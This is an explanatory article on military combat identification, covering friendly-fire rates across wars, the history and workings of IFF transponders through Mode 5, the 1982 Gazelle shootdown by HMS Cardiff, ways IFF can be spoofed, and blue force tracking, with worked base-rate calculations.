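# Combat identification, friend-or-foe systems and friendly fire as precedents for machine identification

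## What combat identification is and how often it fails

Combat identification means determining whether a detected object is friend, enemy or neutral, accurately enough to decide whether to fire at it. The object may be an aircraft, a ship, a vehicle or a person on foot, and whoever decides may have only a few seconds and little more than a spot on a screen. Sometimes the decision is wrong, and a force attacks its own side or its allies. Soldiers call this friendly fire, or fratricide, and it happened long before radar. In 1758, two British detachments, one of them under George Washington, met in fog at dusk near Loyalhanna, Pennsylvania. Each apparently mistook the other for French, and between 13 and 40 men died.

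Since the Second World War, armed forces have used machines for parts of combat identification. Radio equipment challenges an aircraft and checks its reply, computers sort radar contacts into types, and networks plot friendly units on a shared map. Investigators have examined many of the misidentifications in detail, including those in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft. Much of the basic vocabulary comes from *Who Goes There* (1993), a study that the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency, wrote for the US Congress after the Gulf War of 1991.

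### From detection to firing

The Office described an attack as a sequence of detection, classification, decision and firing. Dividing it into six steps is more useful where radars and computers do part of the work.

1. Detect: a blip appears on a radar, something moves among the trees, or a shell lands nearby.
2. Track: a computer links successive detections into a running record of one moving object, with its position, speed and heading. That record is a track.
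3. Classify: the operator or the machine assigns the object to a type. A tank crew works through a series of questions here: rock or vehicle, wheels or tracks, tank or troop carrier.
4. Identify: the operator or the machine settles whose object it is.
5. Authorise: someone with the authority to fire decides, under the rules of engagement, which are the orders that say when and on what evidence a unit may shoot. A missile crew may know that an aircraft is hostile and still hold fire because it is out of range.
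6. Fire: the crew aims and shoots. Modern weapons nearly always go where the crew points them, so most fratricide comes from pointing them at the wrong thing.

Identifying a tank or aircraft as friend or foe is easily confused with classifying it by type, but even a perfect classification may not show which side it is on. In 1991 Syria, an ally of the United States, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France.

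A British case from 25 March 2003 shows how errors carry through the sequence. Outside Basra, the commander of a Challenger 2 tank saw hot spots to his north-west, took them for enemy soldiers, and received permission to fire. His high-explosive round landed near two other Challengers and injured several crewmen. A few minutes later his crew mistook one of those tanks, which was reversing, for an enemy vehicle, fired again, and killed two men in the other. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) summarised the Board of Inquiry's findings in a paper for a military research symposium. Staff had not properly briefed the boundaries between units. The shooting tank's map orientation, gun position indicator and laser range finder were all inaccurate, and accurate plotting would have put the target on the friendly side of a canal. The crew also failed to complete the procedure for identifying a target, and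 none of these errors was caught when the commander asked for permission to fire.

Gadsden and Outteridge also reported the contributing causes of ten incidents between 1991 and 2003. Analysts counted 42 failures of communication or information, 27 of command and control, 27 of procedure, 25 of misidentification and five of equipment. The sample is small, and the analysts used their own judgement to classify the causes. The Office of Technology Assessment raised a further problem with all such tallies. A lost gunner may aim at his own side because he is lost, but he will not shoot unless he also fails to recognise his target, so nearly every case involves a misidentification at the last step, whatever led to it.

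### Where an identity comes from

Evidence about which side an object belongs to can come from a reply, from the object's signature, or from where and when it moves. In an IFF (identification friend or foe) system, an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and the transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An object's signature is its shape, its radar echo, its heat or the radio frequencies it uses. Engineers call identification by signature non-cooperative recognition, because it needs no reply from the object. Location can also be enough. A tank commander in a rear assembly area doesn't consider firing on the dozens of armed vehicles around him, because he knows his own side holds the area.

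These sources can contradict one another. The Office of Technology Assessment described an American tank unit in 1991 that had halted to let a second unit catch up. Radio reports placed all of the second unit behind it. The halted unit destroyed two Iraqi tanks that crossed its front. Minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, heading the same way, and their position and timing suggested that they were Iraqi too. A gunner saw through his thermal sight that they had hot wheels, as American infantry fighting vehicles do, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to the second unit's scouts, who had got ahead unnoticed.

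Knowing where friendly units are can make up for lacking a way to identify them, and vice versa. The chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* in the same study cites a computer simulation of land combat in which fratricide vanished if every unit had either perfect knowledge of positions or perfect IFF. One vendor can therefore claim that better maps would prevent 75 percent of fratricide while another claims the same for better transponders, and both can be right. Knowledge of position appears to matter more in real exercises, at least on the ground. A RAND Corporation analysis of 83 mock battles at the US Army's desert training centre, which uses lasers in place of shells, examined 18 cases of fratricide. Half would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and a third could have been prevented by knowing where a single stray vehicle was. In the remaining sixth, friend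 and enemy were close together and only an identification device would have helped.

### Four answers, and what silence proves

Combat identification classifies a contact as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. Unknown means that the evidence has not settled the matter, and treating it as a mild form of "enemy" is an old and dangerous habit. A correct reply to an IFF question is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a neutral aircraft may carry no military transponder and a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore described question-and-answer systems as friend identifiers. They separate friends from unknowns, and other evidence is needed to identify the enemies among the unknowns.

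How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on the base rate, meaning how common friends, neutrals and enemies are before anyone has evidence about a particular aircraft. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft are flying and five have faulty transponders. There are also five neutral aircraft without the equipment and two enemies, who never reply. Twelve aircraft are silent and two of them are hostile, so a crew that fires on silence alone will be wrong five times out of six. If there were 60 enemies instead of two, and the transponders were just as reliable, 70 aircraft would be silent and the crew would be right six times out of seven.

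### Two errors that pull against each other

A shooter can err by firing on a friend or neutral, or by sparing an enemy who then attacks. If *p* is the chance that the target is an enemy, *F* is the harm of shooting a friend, and *E* is the harm of sparing an enemy, then the average harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from firing and *p* × *E* from holding fire. Firing therefore does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *E*). If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, the shooter should be more than 90 percent sure that the target is an enemy before firing. The threshold falls to 10 percent if sparing an enemy is nine times as bad as shooting a friend.

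Armed forces follow rules with the same logic, though they do not calculate this way in the field. A single attacker that reaches an aircraft carrier can disable it, so in wartime the US Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least harmless, according to *Avoiding Fratricide*. Fighters defending a wide area assumed that a doubtful aircraft might be friendly until something showed otherwise, and could let it pass because there were several layers of defence behind them. A tank crew's situation is more like the carrier's, because the crew is protecting itself and the tank that shoots first usually wins.

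For any fixed quality of evidence, requiring stronger proof before firing reduces deaths from friendly fire but increases deaths from enemy fire. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve, in which they rise again once the requirement becomes too strict. Clear examples of losses caused by too much caution are hard to find. Press reports in 1992 alleged that overly strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape in the opening phase of the Gulf War, and that it later shot down an American jet. The Defense Department thought a surface-to-air missile was the more likely cause of the loss.

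Better evidence reduces both errors at once, and more time often does too. Data from the desert training centre show that fratricide becomes less likely as the range shortens and targets become easier to recognise, but more likely again at the very shortest ranges. Crews at those ranges are in a melee, and their fear and confusion outweigh the benefit of a better view.

### How often it happens

The 1991 Gulf War made fratricide a public issue. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 35 friendly fire deaths among the 148 Americans killed in combat (24 percent) and 72 friendly fire injuries among the 467 wounded (15 percent). Military writers had long put the rate in earlier wars at about 2 percent, so the Gulf War rate looked like a collapse of discipline or technology.

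The 2 percent estimate had weaker support. Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, traced it to the French general Alexandre Percin, who relied on a 1915 hospital survey in which French guns had wounded 2.2 percent of the patients with artillery wounds. Percin thought this figure was "certainly far below reality" but used it because nobody would dispute it. The US Army's Infantry School repeated the total he calculated from it in a textbook before the Second World War. In 1982 the Army historian Charles Shrader concluded from a collection of incidents that the rate was a little under 2 percent, but he later withdrew the estimate.

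Sa'adah, a doctor in the Army Surgeon General's office, instead used surveys in which medical teams had tried to establish what caused each casualty in a given group. He counted the friendly fire casualties again, as far as the records allowed, using the Army's narrow definition, which requires that the shooter meant to hit the enemy.

| Survey | Casualties | Friendly fire among the killed | Friendly fire among the wounded |
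|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 11% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% | n/a |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% of all casualties, killed and wounded together | (see left) |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 15% |

The Vietnam figure is rough. It includes only wounds from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have, and leaves out grenades and mortars, which both sides used and which caused many of the friendly-fire casualties in the Pacific surveys.

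The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from this material that 15 to 20 percent "may be the norm", which is somewhat higher than the 11 to 14 percent overall found in most of the larger surveys in the table. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, an Army paper that draws on medical records from most of the century's conflicts, estimates 10 to 15 percent, which fits the table better. Even this range is based on a few units in the jungles of the Pacific and Burma, plus Vietnam, and nobody made comparable surveys of the major European campaigns. There is still strong evidence against the 2 percent figure, because every detailed survey found a rate several times higher.

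The 24 percent figure for 1991 is also uncertain. Sa'adah regarded the Gulf counts as minimums because investigators had looked into suspicious cases but had not established the origin of every wound. However, the 35 dead include seven Marines killed by a malfunctioning air-launched missile and a soldier killed by an artillery round that burst early. Under the narrow definition these eight deaths are accidents, and excluding them lowers the count to 27 of 148, or 18 percent.

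Most of the apparent jump comes from how the share is calculated. It is friendly-fire deaths divided by all combat deaths, and in 1991 the enemy killed very few Americans. Had Iraqi forces killed 1,000 instead of 113, the same 35 deaths would have made up 3 percent. Short wars against weak opponents will therefore produce high percentages even when crews make no more mistakes than before. The Office of Technology Assessment added that Americans fired most of the rounds, and that American tank shells contained depleted uranium, which leaves a trace on whatever it hits, so investigators could prove cases that would have been recorded as enemy action in earlier wars. The Defense Department also blamed inexperience in a short war, but Sa'adah found no sign in the older surveys that friendly fire declined overall as troops gained experience.

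The friendly fire rate depends on the denominator. The 35 friendly fire deaths were 12 percent of all 298 American deaths in the operation, including accidents. They equaled well under 1 percent of the number of Iraqis killed, 20,000 or more, which some Army analysts preferred as the comparison. CBS News' *Friendly Fire Deaths At All-Time Low* gives friendly fire's share of deaths in 1991 as 17 percent, but this looks like an error, since 17 percent matches its share of killed and wounded together, 107 of 615.

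Gadsden and Outteridge count 19 friendly-fire deaths among the 139 Americans and six among the 33 Britons who died from all causes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. As a share of combat deaths alone, the measure used for the 24 percent figure, friendly fire accounts for 17 percent of the American deaths and 43 percent of the British. The British percentage means little because it is based on only 14 combat deaths.

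Official numbers for the years that followed are far lower. According to Army data in Salon's *Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?* (2009), fratricide caused 24 of 3,059 soldiers' deaths in Iraq (0.78 percent) and six of 484 in Afghanistan (1.24 percent). A 2010 Army laboratory study, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised, counted 55 Army incidents and the same total of 30 deaths between September 2001 and March 2008, with incidents becoming more frequent from 2004 to 2007.

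An Army spokesman attributed the low rate to training, leadership and better equipment. Geoffrey Wawro, a military historian, told Salon that so low a rate was "almost impossible", and Andrew Bacevich, a retired colonel and historian, did not believe it either. Some of the fall is probably real. Army officials pointed out that 1991 was a brief and extremely violent war in open desert, unlike six years in Iraqi towns, and the same arithmetic that inflated the Gulf share lowers the Iraq share. But commanders had reasons to avoid the friendly-fire label, and several families learned the truth late. The Army first reported that Jesse Buryj had died in a vehicle crash, and took nine months to tell his parents that American or Polish fire had killed him. It took more than a year to admit friendly fire in the death of Kenneth Ballard. The available data do not show how much of the fall came from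 fewer mistakes and how much from fewer admissions.

Later figures are scattered. *The long, unfortunate history of friendly fire accidents in U.S. conflicts* (Benac, 2014) reported that a single American airstrike in Afghanistan killed five Americans in June 2014. That is nearly as many friendly-fire deaths as the Army had acknowledged there in the war's first seven years. USAFacts' *How many people have died in the US military, and how?* lists 13 American deaths up to 13 May in the operation against Iran that began in February 2026: seven in hostile action and six in a helicopter crash that officials attributed to neither hostile nor friendly fire. Earlier counts took a long time to correct, so this one is provisional.

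## Question-and-answer identification by transponder

American aircraft and ships carried the Mark XII IFF system for decades. Mark XII is a protocol, an agreed set of frequencies, pulse lengths and timings, and any manufacturer can build equipment that follows it. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Mark XII sets went from vacuum tubes to transistors without a change of protocol. Mode 4 is the system's encrypted question-and-reply format. Mode 5 is the newer format that replaces it, and the upgraded system is called the Mark XIIA.

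### One exchange, step by step

Suppose that a radar has detected an aircraft and the operator questions it in Mode 4.

1. Question: the interrogator's antenna points the same way as the radar beam and transmits at 1,030 megahertz. Four pulses synchronise the receiver, and up to 32 more carry encrypted data.
2. Direction check: every antenna leaks some energy sideways, which could set off transponders on aircraft that nobody meant to question. Some interrogators therefore send an extra pulse in every direction except the one in which they are pointing. A transponder that receives the extra pulse more strongly than the question does not reply.
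3. Cryptographic check: the transponder tests the pattern of data pulses with a secret key. A valid pattern indicates that a friendly interrogator produced the question, and the transponder ignores anything else.
4. Reply: the transponder sends three pulses at 1,090 megahertz in all directions. It can start them after any of 16 different delays, so the delay carries a little information too.
5. Display: the equipment matches the reply to a radar echo by its direction and marks that echo on the operator's screen.

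When no reply appears on the screen, the operator cannot tell whether the transponder is dead, the question failed the cryptographic check, or the reply was lost in interference.

Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2023) simplify the cryptography to two messages. A fighter sends a number, N, and a bomber returns N encrypted under a key, K, that only friends hold. An enemy who overhears N can't work out the answer without K. In Mode 4, the transponder also checks that the question is valid before answering.

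Transponders are cheaper than interrogators because they need only a simple antenna that transmits in all directions, while interrogators need one that can be aimed. In 1993 many American interceptors carried transponders but no interrogators, so their pilots could prove they were friendly but could not query other aircraft.

### From wartime sets to Mode 4

The earliest attempts altered the radar echo. In 1937 the British ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft, with a switch in the middle that a cam opened and closed. This changed how strongly each aircraft reflected radar waves, so its blip grew and shrank in a recognisable pattern. The method worked for single aircraft, but in a formation one aircraft's switch would open as another's closed, and the pattern was lost. Two years later the US Navy got a similar effect with rotating rods on top of a destroyer, but an enemy could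 easily have copied them.

Transponders, which transmit a pulse of their own, replaced these devices.

| System | What it fixed | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I and II | A friendly aircraft answered each radar pulse and showed up brightly on the screen | The set had to cover every radar frequency in use, and these multiplied |
| Mark III, 1941 | Questions and replies moved to their own band, whatever the radar's frequency | Questions and replies shared that band |
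| Mark V, begun 1942 | Questions at 1,030 megahertz and replies at 1,090 | Engineers finished it only after the war |
| Mark X | A dozen channels for questions and replies | Every friend gave the same reply |
| Mark X with selective identification | 4,096 possible replies, enough to pick out a particular aircraft | An enemy could send a question that the transponder would answer |
| Mark XII with Mode 4, from a programme begun in 1954 | Transponders ignored questions without valid encryption | An enemy could record a valid question and replay it until the code changed |

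The frequencies of 1942 are still in use, as is a pulse spacing set by accident. Engineers had meant the time slots in a Mark X reply to be 3 microseconds wide. According to oral history at the US Naval Research Laboratory, the first delivery of a component measured 2.9, and the researchers used it anyway. The pulses that mark the start and end of a reply are therefore 20.3 microseconds apart instead of 21. A protocol is hard to change once thousands of sets depend on it, which is part of the reason each improvement in IFF has taken so long.

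Civil aviation had access to the Mark X formats by 1953. Airliners and military aircraft answer the same question, which the military calls Mode 3 and civilians call Mode A, with a four-digit code. Air traffic controllers depend on these replies, but the replies are weak evidence that an aircraft is friendly because anyone with a transponder can send one. Only the encrypted modes make a reply hard for an enemy to fake.

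### Mode 5 and its slow arrival

Mark XII crews set Mode 4 codes into the transponder mechanically from printed keys. The code changed once a day, according to Avionics International (2019), so a recorded question could stay useful to an enemy for hours. The Mark XV, a planned successor, would have changed codes about once a second and spread each pulse across a broad band of frequencies, making the signal harder to intercept or jam. This required synchronized clocks on thousands of aircraft and ships, and the services needed at least 17,000 sets. The programme ended in December 1990 because its complexity and cost kept growing. The Office of Technology Assessment questioned the value of an IFF system too expensive to put on every platform, since a friend without a set gives no reply.

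Mode 5 provides part of what the Mark XV promised, with codes that change every few seconds. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes two further changes. Transponders randomly vary the delay before they reply, so that answers from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. A shooter can also send a "lethal interrogation", a last question before firing, which a transponder answers even in standby.

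Each American service developed its own equipment, and testers worried that the sets would not work together. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, an early assessment, found "no coherent acquisition or test strategy" and warned that some of the equipment might fail to prevent fratricide. Around 2009 DOT&E reported that tests had produced false targets, identities that swapped between tracks, and reliability below the required level. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the Air Force tested a prototype interrogator for its AWACS radar aircraft, the programme manager explained that vendors often read the same specification differently. The prototype told friend from foe after a small change to its codes.

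The most informative public test took place off the US East Coast in June 2013. Over two weeks, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties while radars, ships and other aircraft questioned them. Equipment on F-15 and F-16 fighters, several helicopters and the Army's Sentinel radar worked together. The Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipboard Aegis system did worse, and neither could make full use of lethal interrogation. This matters because their crews usually cannot see the aircraft they fire at, which makes a last question before firing especially important. DOT&E put the details in a classified report. Aegis could not come online at the start because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications over Link 16, the radio data link on which units share positions and tracks,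 because they used different versions of the message standard. DOT&E called for Patriot and Aegis to be in another joint test, which it expected in fiscal year 2017 or 2018.

Fielding went ahead in the meantime. Armada International dates the first operational capability on American aircraft to 2014, and according to DOT&E, the Joint Chiefs required full capability by fiscal year 2020. ExecutiveBiz reported that the National Security Agency, NATO and the Joint Chiefs told forces to move their aircraft from Mode 4 to Mode 5 by 30 June 2020. BAE Systems (2020) announced certification of a Mode 5 transponder for the F-22 fighter in November, more than four months after the deadline, though the announcement does not show which transponders the F-22 fleet carried in June. DOT&E still listed every Mode 5 development and integration programme for oversight in fiscal year 2020.

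Mode 5 is well established in terms of numbers produced. *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*, from the US Navy's aviation command NAVAIR, announced the 10,000th transponder of one Navy-developed type, for use across the Navy, Army and Coast Guard. Production numbers are weaker evidence than test results, but the Patriot and Aegis results above are more than a decade old. The problems may not be over. According to *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, an article on the Norwegian air defence blog Norsk luftvern, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had repeated IFF faults, including a failure to display Mode 5 data, in the days before it shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

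### Why a friend may stay silent

A friendly aircraft can fail to answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its loyalties:

- Equipment fault: the transponder may be broken. The interrogator may also be at fault, in which case every friend within range appears silent at once.
- Wrong or expired code: a transponder in perfect order can't validate today's question with yesterday's key. Someone has to load the new key correctly, and for Mode 5 the US Navy's key management system did not at first teach all the steps, according to NAVAIR's *PMA-213 Crypto Modernization office receives kudos from NSA*. The office concerned put together a stopgap course.
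- Switched off: a pilot may turn the set off to avoid giving away the aircraft's position, or the set may interfere with other equipment.
- Blocked signal: IFF works along a line of sight, so a hill can block it, and an enemy can jam it. Crowded skies are a problem too. On busy air routes dozens of radars may send an aircraft hundreds of questions a second between them, which can leave its transponder unable to answer the one that matters.
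- Ally without the set: in 1993 few American allies used the Mark XII. Allies can buy the newer equipment, but the DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles foreign arms sales, requires approval from the National Security Agency for the encryption devices. The buyer must then request keys from an American military office in Florida. An ally who joins a coalition at short notice may therefore have no way to reply.

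Some of these failures are brief, such as a reply spoiled by a passing jammer, but others last a whole war, because an aircraft without a transponder never replies.

### The Gazelle and HMS Cardiff

On the clear, moonlit night of 6 June 1982, during the Falklands War, a British Army Gazelle helicopter left the headquarters of 5 Infantry Brigade at Darwin for Pleasant Peak, 19 nautical miles away, where a new radio relay station was malfunctioning. It carried two aircrew, the commander of the signals squadron and a technician. The British destroyer HMS Cardiff, off the east coast, fired Sea Dart missiles at the helicopter and killed all four men.

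The Gazelle had IFF equipment, but it was switched off. The defence minister John Stanley told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1986) that the equipment interfered at the time with other weapon systems critical to the battle. According to doc.surf's *1982 British Army Gazelle friendly fire incident*, an encyclopaedia-style article, it interfered with the Army's Rapier anti-aircraft missile, and nobody had told the Navy that Army helicopters were flying without IFF. Stanley's answers to Parliament contain neither detail, so the evidence for both is weaker than for the rest of the account.

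In a later answer, printed in Hansard (1987), Stanley set out what Cardiff's crew knew. The ship had orders to stop Argentine aircraft from using the airfield at Port Stanley, and had engaged one that was trying to do so three or four nights earlier. The new contact was heading for the airfield along a route that Argentine aircraft had used before. Nobody had forecast a friendly flight, the crew did not know that the relay station existed, and the contact gave no IFF reply. The crew judged it to be an Argentine aircraft, probably an aeroplane, and fired in accordance with the approved criteria.

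Each of these observations was accurate, but two of them, the missing forecast and the missing reply, were also bound to occur on a friendly flight of this kind. The brigade's procedures did not require it to tell anyone outside the brigade about a flight within its own airspace, even though the ship's missile zone covered much of the same area. Silence is evidence of an enemy only if a friend would probably have replied, and if Army helicopters were flying with IFF off, a friendly one could not have.

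The board of inquiry blamed an accumulation of errors among naval and military staffs at all levels, and recommended no action against any individual. Establishing the cause had taken years. Scientists tested missile fragments from the wreck in 1982 and wrongly concluded that they had not come from a Sea Dart. The Army then gave a coroner evidence that an enemy missile had destroyed the helicopter. A 1985 review found that the fragments were inconclusive, and the Ministry of Defence decided that Cardiff's missile was probably responsible. Officials told the families in May 1986, after the four deaths had been recorded as enemy action for almost four years.

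### How an enemy can use the system

An enemy can abuse IFF by triggering a friendly transponder, which reveals the aircraft's position and identity, or by obtaining a valid reply and passing as a friend. The Office of Technology Assessment called the first exploitation and the second spoofing.

The simplest way to trigger replies is to record a genuine question and broadcast it again, which passes the transponder's cryptographic check because the question is valid. An adversary could also guess questions. The Office thought that modern electronics could send scores of guesses a second and put the number of possible questions in the thousands, so a search would take a few minutes. That number looks low for Mode 4. If all 32 data pulses varied freely, there would be about four billion patterns, and searching them at 50 guesses a second would take more than two years. The threat from guessing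 therefore depends on what share of the patterns a transponder accepts.

An enemy who faked a reply by picking one of the 16 possible delays at random would be right one time in 16. If the interrogator sent four challenges and the correct delay changed unpredictably each time, the chance of getting all four right would fall to one in 65,536.

Rapid code changes defeat recordings. In the late 1960s the US Navy flight-tested a system that switched codes so quickly that a recorded question was out of date before an enemy could replay it, and Mode 5 works on the same principle. Rapid changes do less against a live relay, which the Cambridge slides present as a puzzle for students. A fighter challenges an enemy bomber with a number. The bomber cannot encrypt it, so it immediately sends the number to the fighter's own wingman. The wingman's equipment treats it as an ordinary challenge and returns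 the right answer, which the bomber passes on to the fighter. No key has leaked, and every message is genuine and fresh. However, radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so relaying through an aircraft some distance away delays the reply measurably, and in principle an interrogator with strict timing could reject it.

There is much less evidence that enemies have done these things in combat than that they could. The effect on friendly pilots is well documented. Several experienced pilots told the Office that in Vietnam they turned off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace, and others described doing the same on later missions around the Mediterranean. They feared that enemy questions, or even friendly ones, would reveal them. Their testimony is good evidence of this fear, which was enough to put the system out of use, but it does not show how often an enemy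 triggered a transponder or whether anyone lost an aircraft because of it. The Cambridge slides show that a relay can defeat a simple challenge-and-reply protocol, but a claim that one was used in a particular battle needs separate evidence, such as records from the units involved.

Claims about jamming call for the same caution. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived. Investigators reportedly considered whether Iran had jammed the IFF interrogators in Kuwait, but this explanation is doubtful. Norsk luftvern also reported that most outside analysts thought the Iranian jammers were too far away, and it gave poor integration between separately purchased air defence systems as a competing explanation.

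### What silence proves

How strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy depends on the base rate of enemies among the targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Board gave this as a ratio of 4,000 friends to one enemy, though dividing the two numbers gives about 4,600.

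With 4,000 friends for each enemy, if enemies never reply and a fraction *f* of friends fail to reply, there are 4,000 × *f* silent friends for each silent enemy. The chance that a silent object is an enemy is then 1 / (1 + 4,000 × *f*). If 2 percent of friends fail to reply, there are 80 silent friends for each silent enemy, and the chance is 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent. If 0.1 percent fail, there are four silent friends, and the chance is 1 in 5.

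| Friends that fail to reply | Silent friends per silent enemy | Chance that a silent object is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 80 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.003% (1 in 36,000) | 0.11 | 90% |

In the 2 percent case, silence raises the chance that the object is an enemy almost fifty times, from 1 in 4,001 to 1 in 81, but the object is still almost certainly a friend. Silence alone would meet the nine-to-one shooter's 90 percent threshold only if fewer than one friend in 36,000 failed to reply.

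The failure rates in the table are assumptions. The Board's public summary says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, but it gives no rate. The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is also only illustrative, because it compares aircraft sorties with ballistic missiles, which differ greatly in speed and path. A calculation for a real crew would count the friends and enemies that might look alike on its screen at that moment, and the resulting ratio could be much higher or lower.

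Repeating the question helps when interference comes and goes. If each question failed independently 2 percent of the time, only 0.04 percent of friends would miss two in a row, and 0.0008 percent would miss three. Silence after a third question would then mean an enemy about 97 percent of the time. But many causes of silence persist from one question to the next. Repetition would not have helped the Gazelle, whose set was off for the whole flight, and it does not help an aircraft with the wrong key or an ally with no set.

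## Position reports and markings for friendly ground forces

The Gazelle that HMS Cardiff shot down carried a transponder, but most tanks and trucks have never had one, and soldiers on foot almost never do. On the ground, a missing reply is therefore usually no evidence of an enemy. Armies have mostly relied instead on units reporting their positions to one another and marking themselves so that friendly gunners and pilots can recognise them.

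### Why a tank rarely carries a transponder

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that engineers were still developing question-and-answer sets for land vehicles. American tanks that cost millions of dollars each did not have compasses, because a magnetic compass does not work inside a 60-ton steel vehicle.

IFF is harder in ground combat. A tank gunner may need to interrogate one vehicle among several only metres apart, which takes a very narrow radio beam. At Mark XII's frequency of 1,030 megahertz, an antenna 30 centimetres wide would spread its beam across nearly 70 degrees. At a wavelength of 8 millimetres, the same antenna gives a beam of about 2 degrees, which is some 65 metres wide at a range of 2 kilometres. Every tank is also both a shooter and a target, so each needs an interrogator and a transponder. An infantryman would have to carry the set and its batteries on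 top of his other equipment.

After the Gulf War, the US Army planned to field a millimetre-wave question-and-answer set in less than five years, and something better in seven or more. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress that it could press for the quick, imperfect set or wait for the better one and risk another war before it was ready. The quick set became the Battlefield Combat Identification System. The Army tested it during the 1990s but never fitted it across its armoured force.

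The Office's 1993 argument about costs helps explain why position reporting looked like the better purchase. An identification set does little except prevent friendly fire, while better navigation and radios also help a unit manoeuvre and concentrate its weapons, so only part of their cost should count as spending on preventing friendly fire. If a navigation set costs $20,000 and three-quarters of its value lies in fighting better, only $5,000 should be compared with the cost of an identification set.

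Ground-attack aircraft might also need two identification systems if land and air forces adopted different ones, because fighters can shoot at these aircraft, and the aircraft can shoot at tanks. Tanks and fighters cannot shoot at each other, so they do not need to identify each other.

The Army's past incidents also suggested a need for position reports. It had sorted 58 incidents of direct-fire fratricide from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause, and blamed poor coordination for 45 percent and misidentified targets for 26 percent. *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a case of this kind from 1991. Leaders in an armoured cavalry squadron did not work out where they and their troops were, and crossed a boundary beyond which they knew there might be friendly forces. Their soldiers fired on what they took for enemy troops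 around some buildings, killing one American engineer and wounding another as the two waited on a supply route for a recovery vehicle. The squadron also broke orders not to fire across the boundary and not to fire unless fired upon.

### How blue force tracking works

Blue is the colour of friendly units on Western military maps. Blue force tracking keeps their symbols up to date automatically:

1. Fix: a receiver in the vehicle calculates its position from navigation satellites.
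2. Report: the vehicle's computer sends out that position with the time and the unit's identity, either at set intervals or after the vehicle has moved a set distance.
3. Relay: a radio network passes the report to nearby vehicles, or a communications satellite carries it to a ground station that distributes it more widely.
4. Icon: computers in other vehicles and headquarters draw a blue symbol at the reported position, and leave it there until the next report.

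Position reporting requires no interrogation, so a gunner can see on a map where a friendly unit is without aiming anything at it. However, the map shows where units were when they last reported. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 kilometres in five minutes, so a five-minute-old icon can be off by that distance. If the viewer doesn't know which way the vehicle went, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres.

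| Age of the report | Soldier walking at 5 km/h | Vehicle at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14 m | 110 m |
| 1 minute | 80 m | 670 m |
| 5 minutes | 420 m | 3.3 km |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 km | 10 km |

More frequent reports reduce the position error but add network traffic. If 1,000 vehicles report every five minutes, the network carries about three reports a second, compared with 100 if they report every ten seconds. Reporting each time a vehicle moves a set distance avoids unnecessary reports from parked vehicles, whose last reports are still correct, but it limits the error only if the reports get through.

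Even with a fully up-to-date map, a gunner has to decide whether the shape in his sight and a symbol on his screen are the same object. For that he needs his own position, the direction his gun is pointing and the range to the target. An error of 10 degrees in direction moves a target 2 kilometres away by about 350 metres on the map, enough to put it on top of the wrong icon or on none. The Challenger crew outside Basra in 2003 had inaccurate readings of this sort.

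### An empty patch of map

An area with no blue icons may still contain friendly forces. A vehicle may have no tracker, its tracker may have failed, or it may belong to an ally on another network. The absence of icons is therefore more reliable evidence that an area is clear of friendly forces when a larger share of them report their positions.

Suppose a gunner sees a vehicle where the map shows none, and would otherwise have thought it equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If the map shows 95 percent of friendly vehicles, then out of 100 friendly and 100 hostile vehicles, it omits 5 friendly ones and all the hostile ones. The chance that he is looking at a friendly vehicle is therefore 5 in 105, or about 5 percent. If an ally without trackers supplies half the friendly vehicles, the map omits more than half of them, and the chance rises to 34 percent. If friendly vehicles also outnumber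 hostile ones by twenty to one in the area, the chance is 91 percent, even though the map looks the same.

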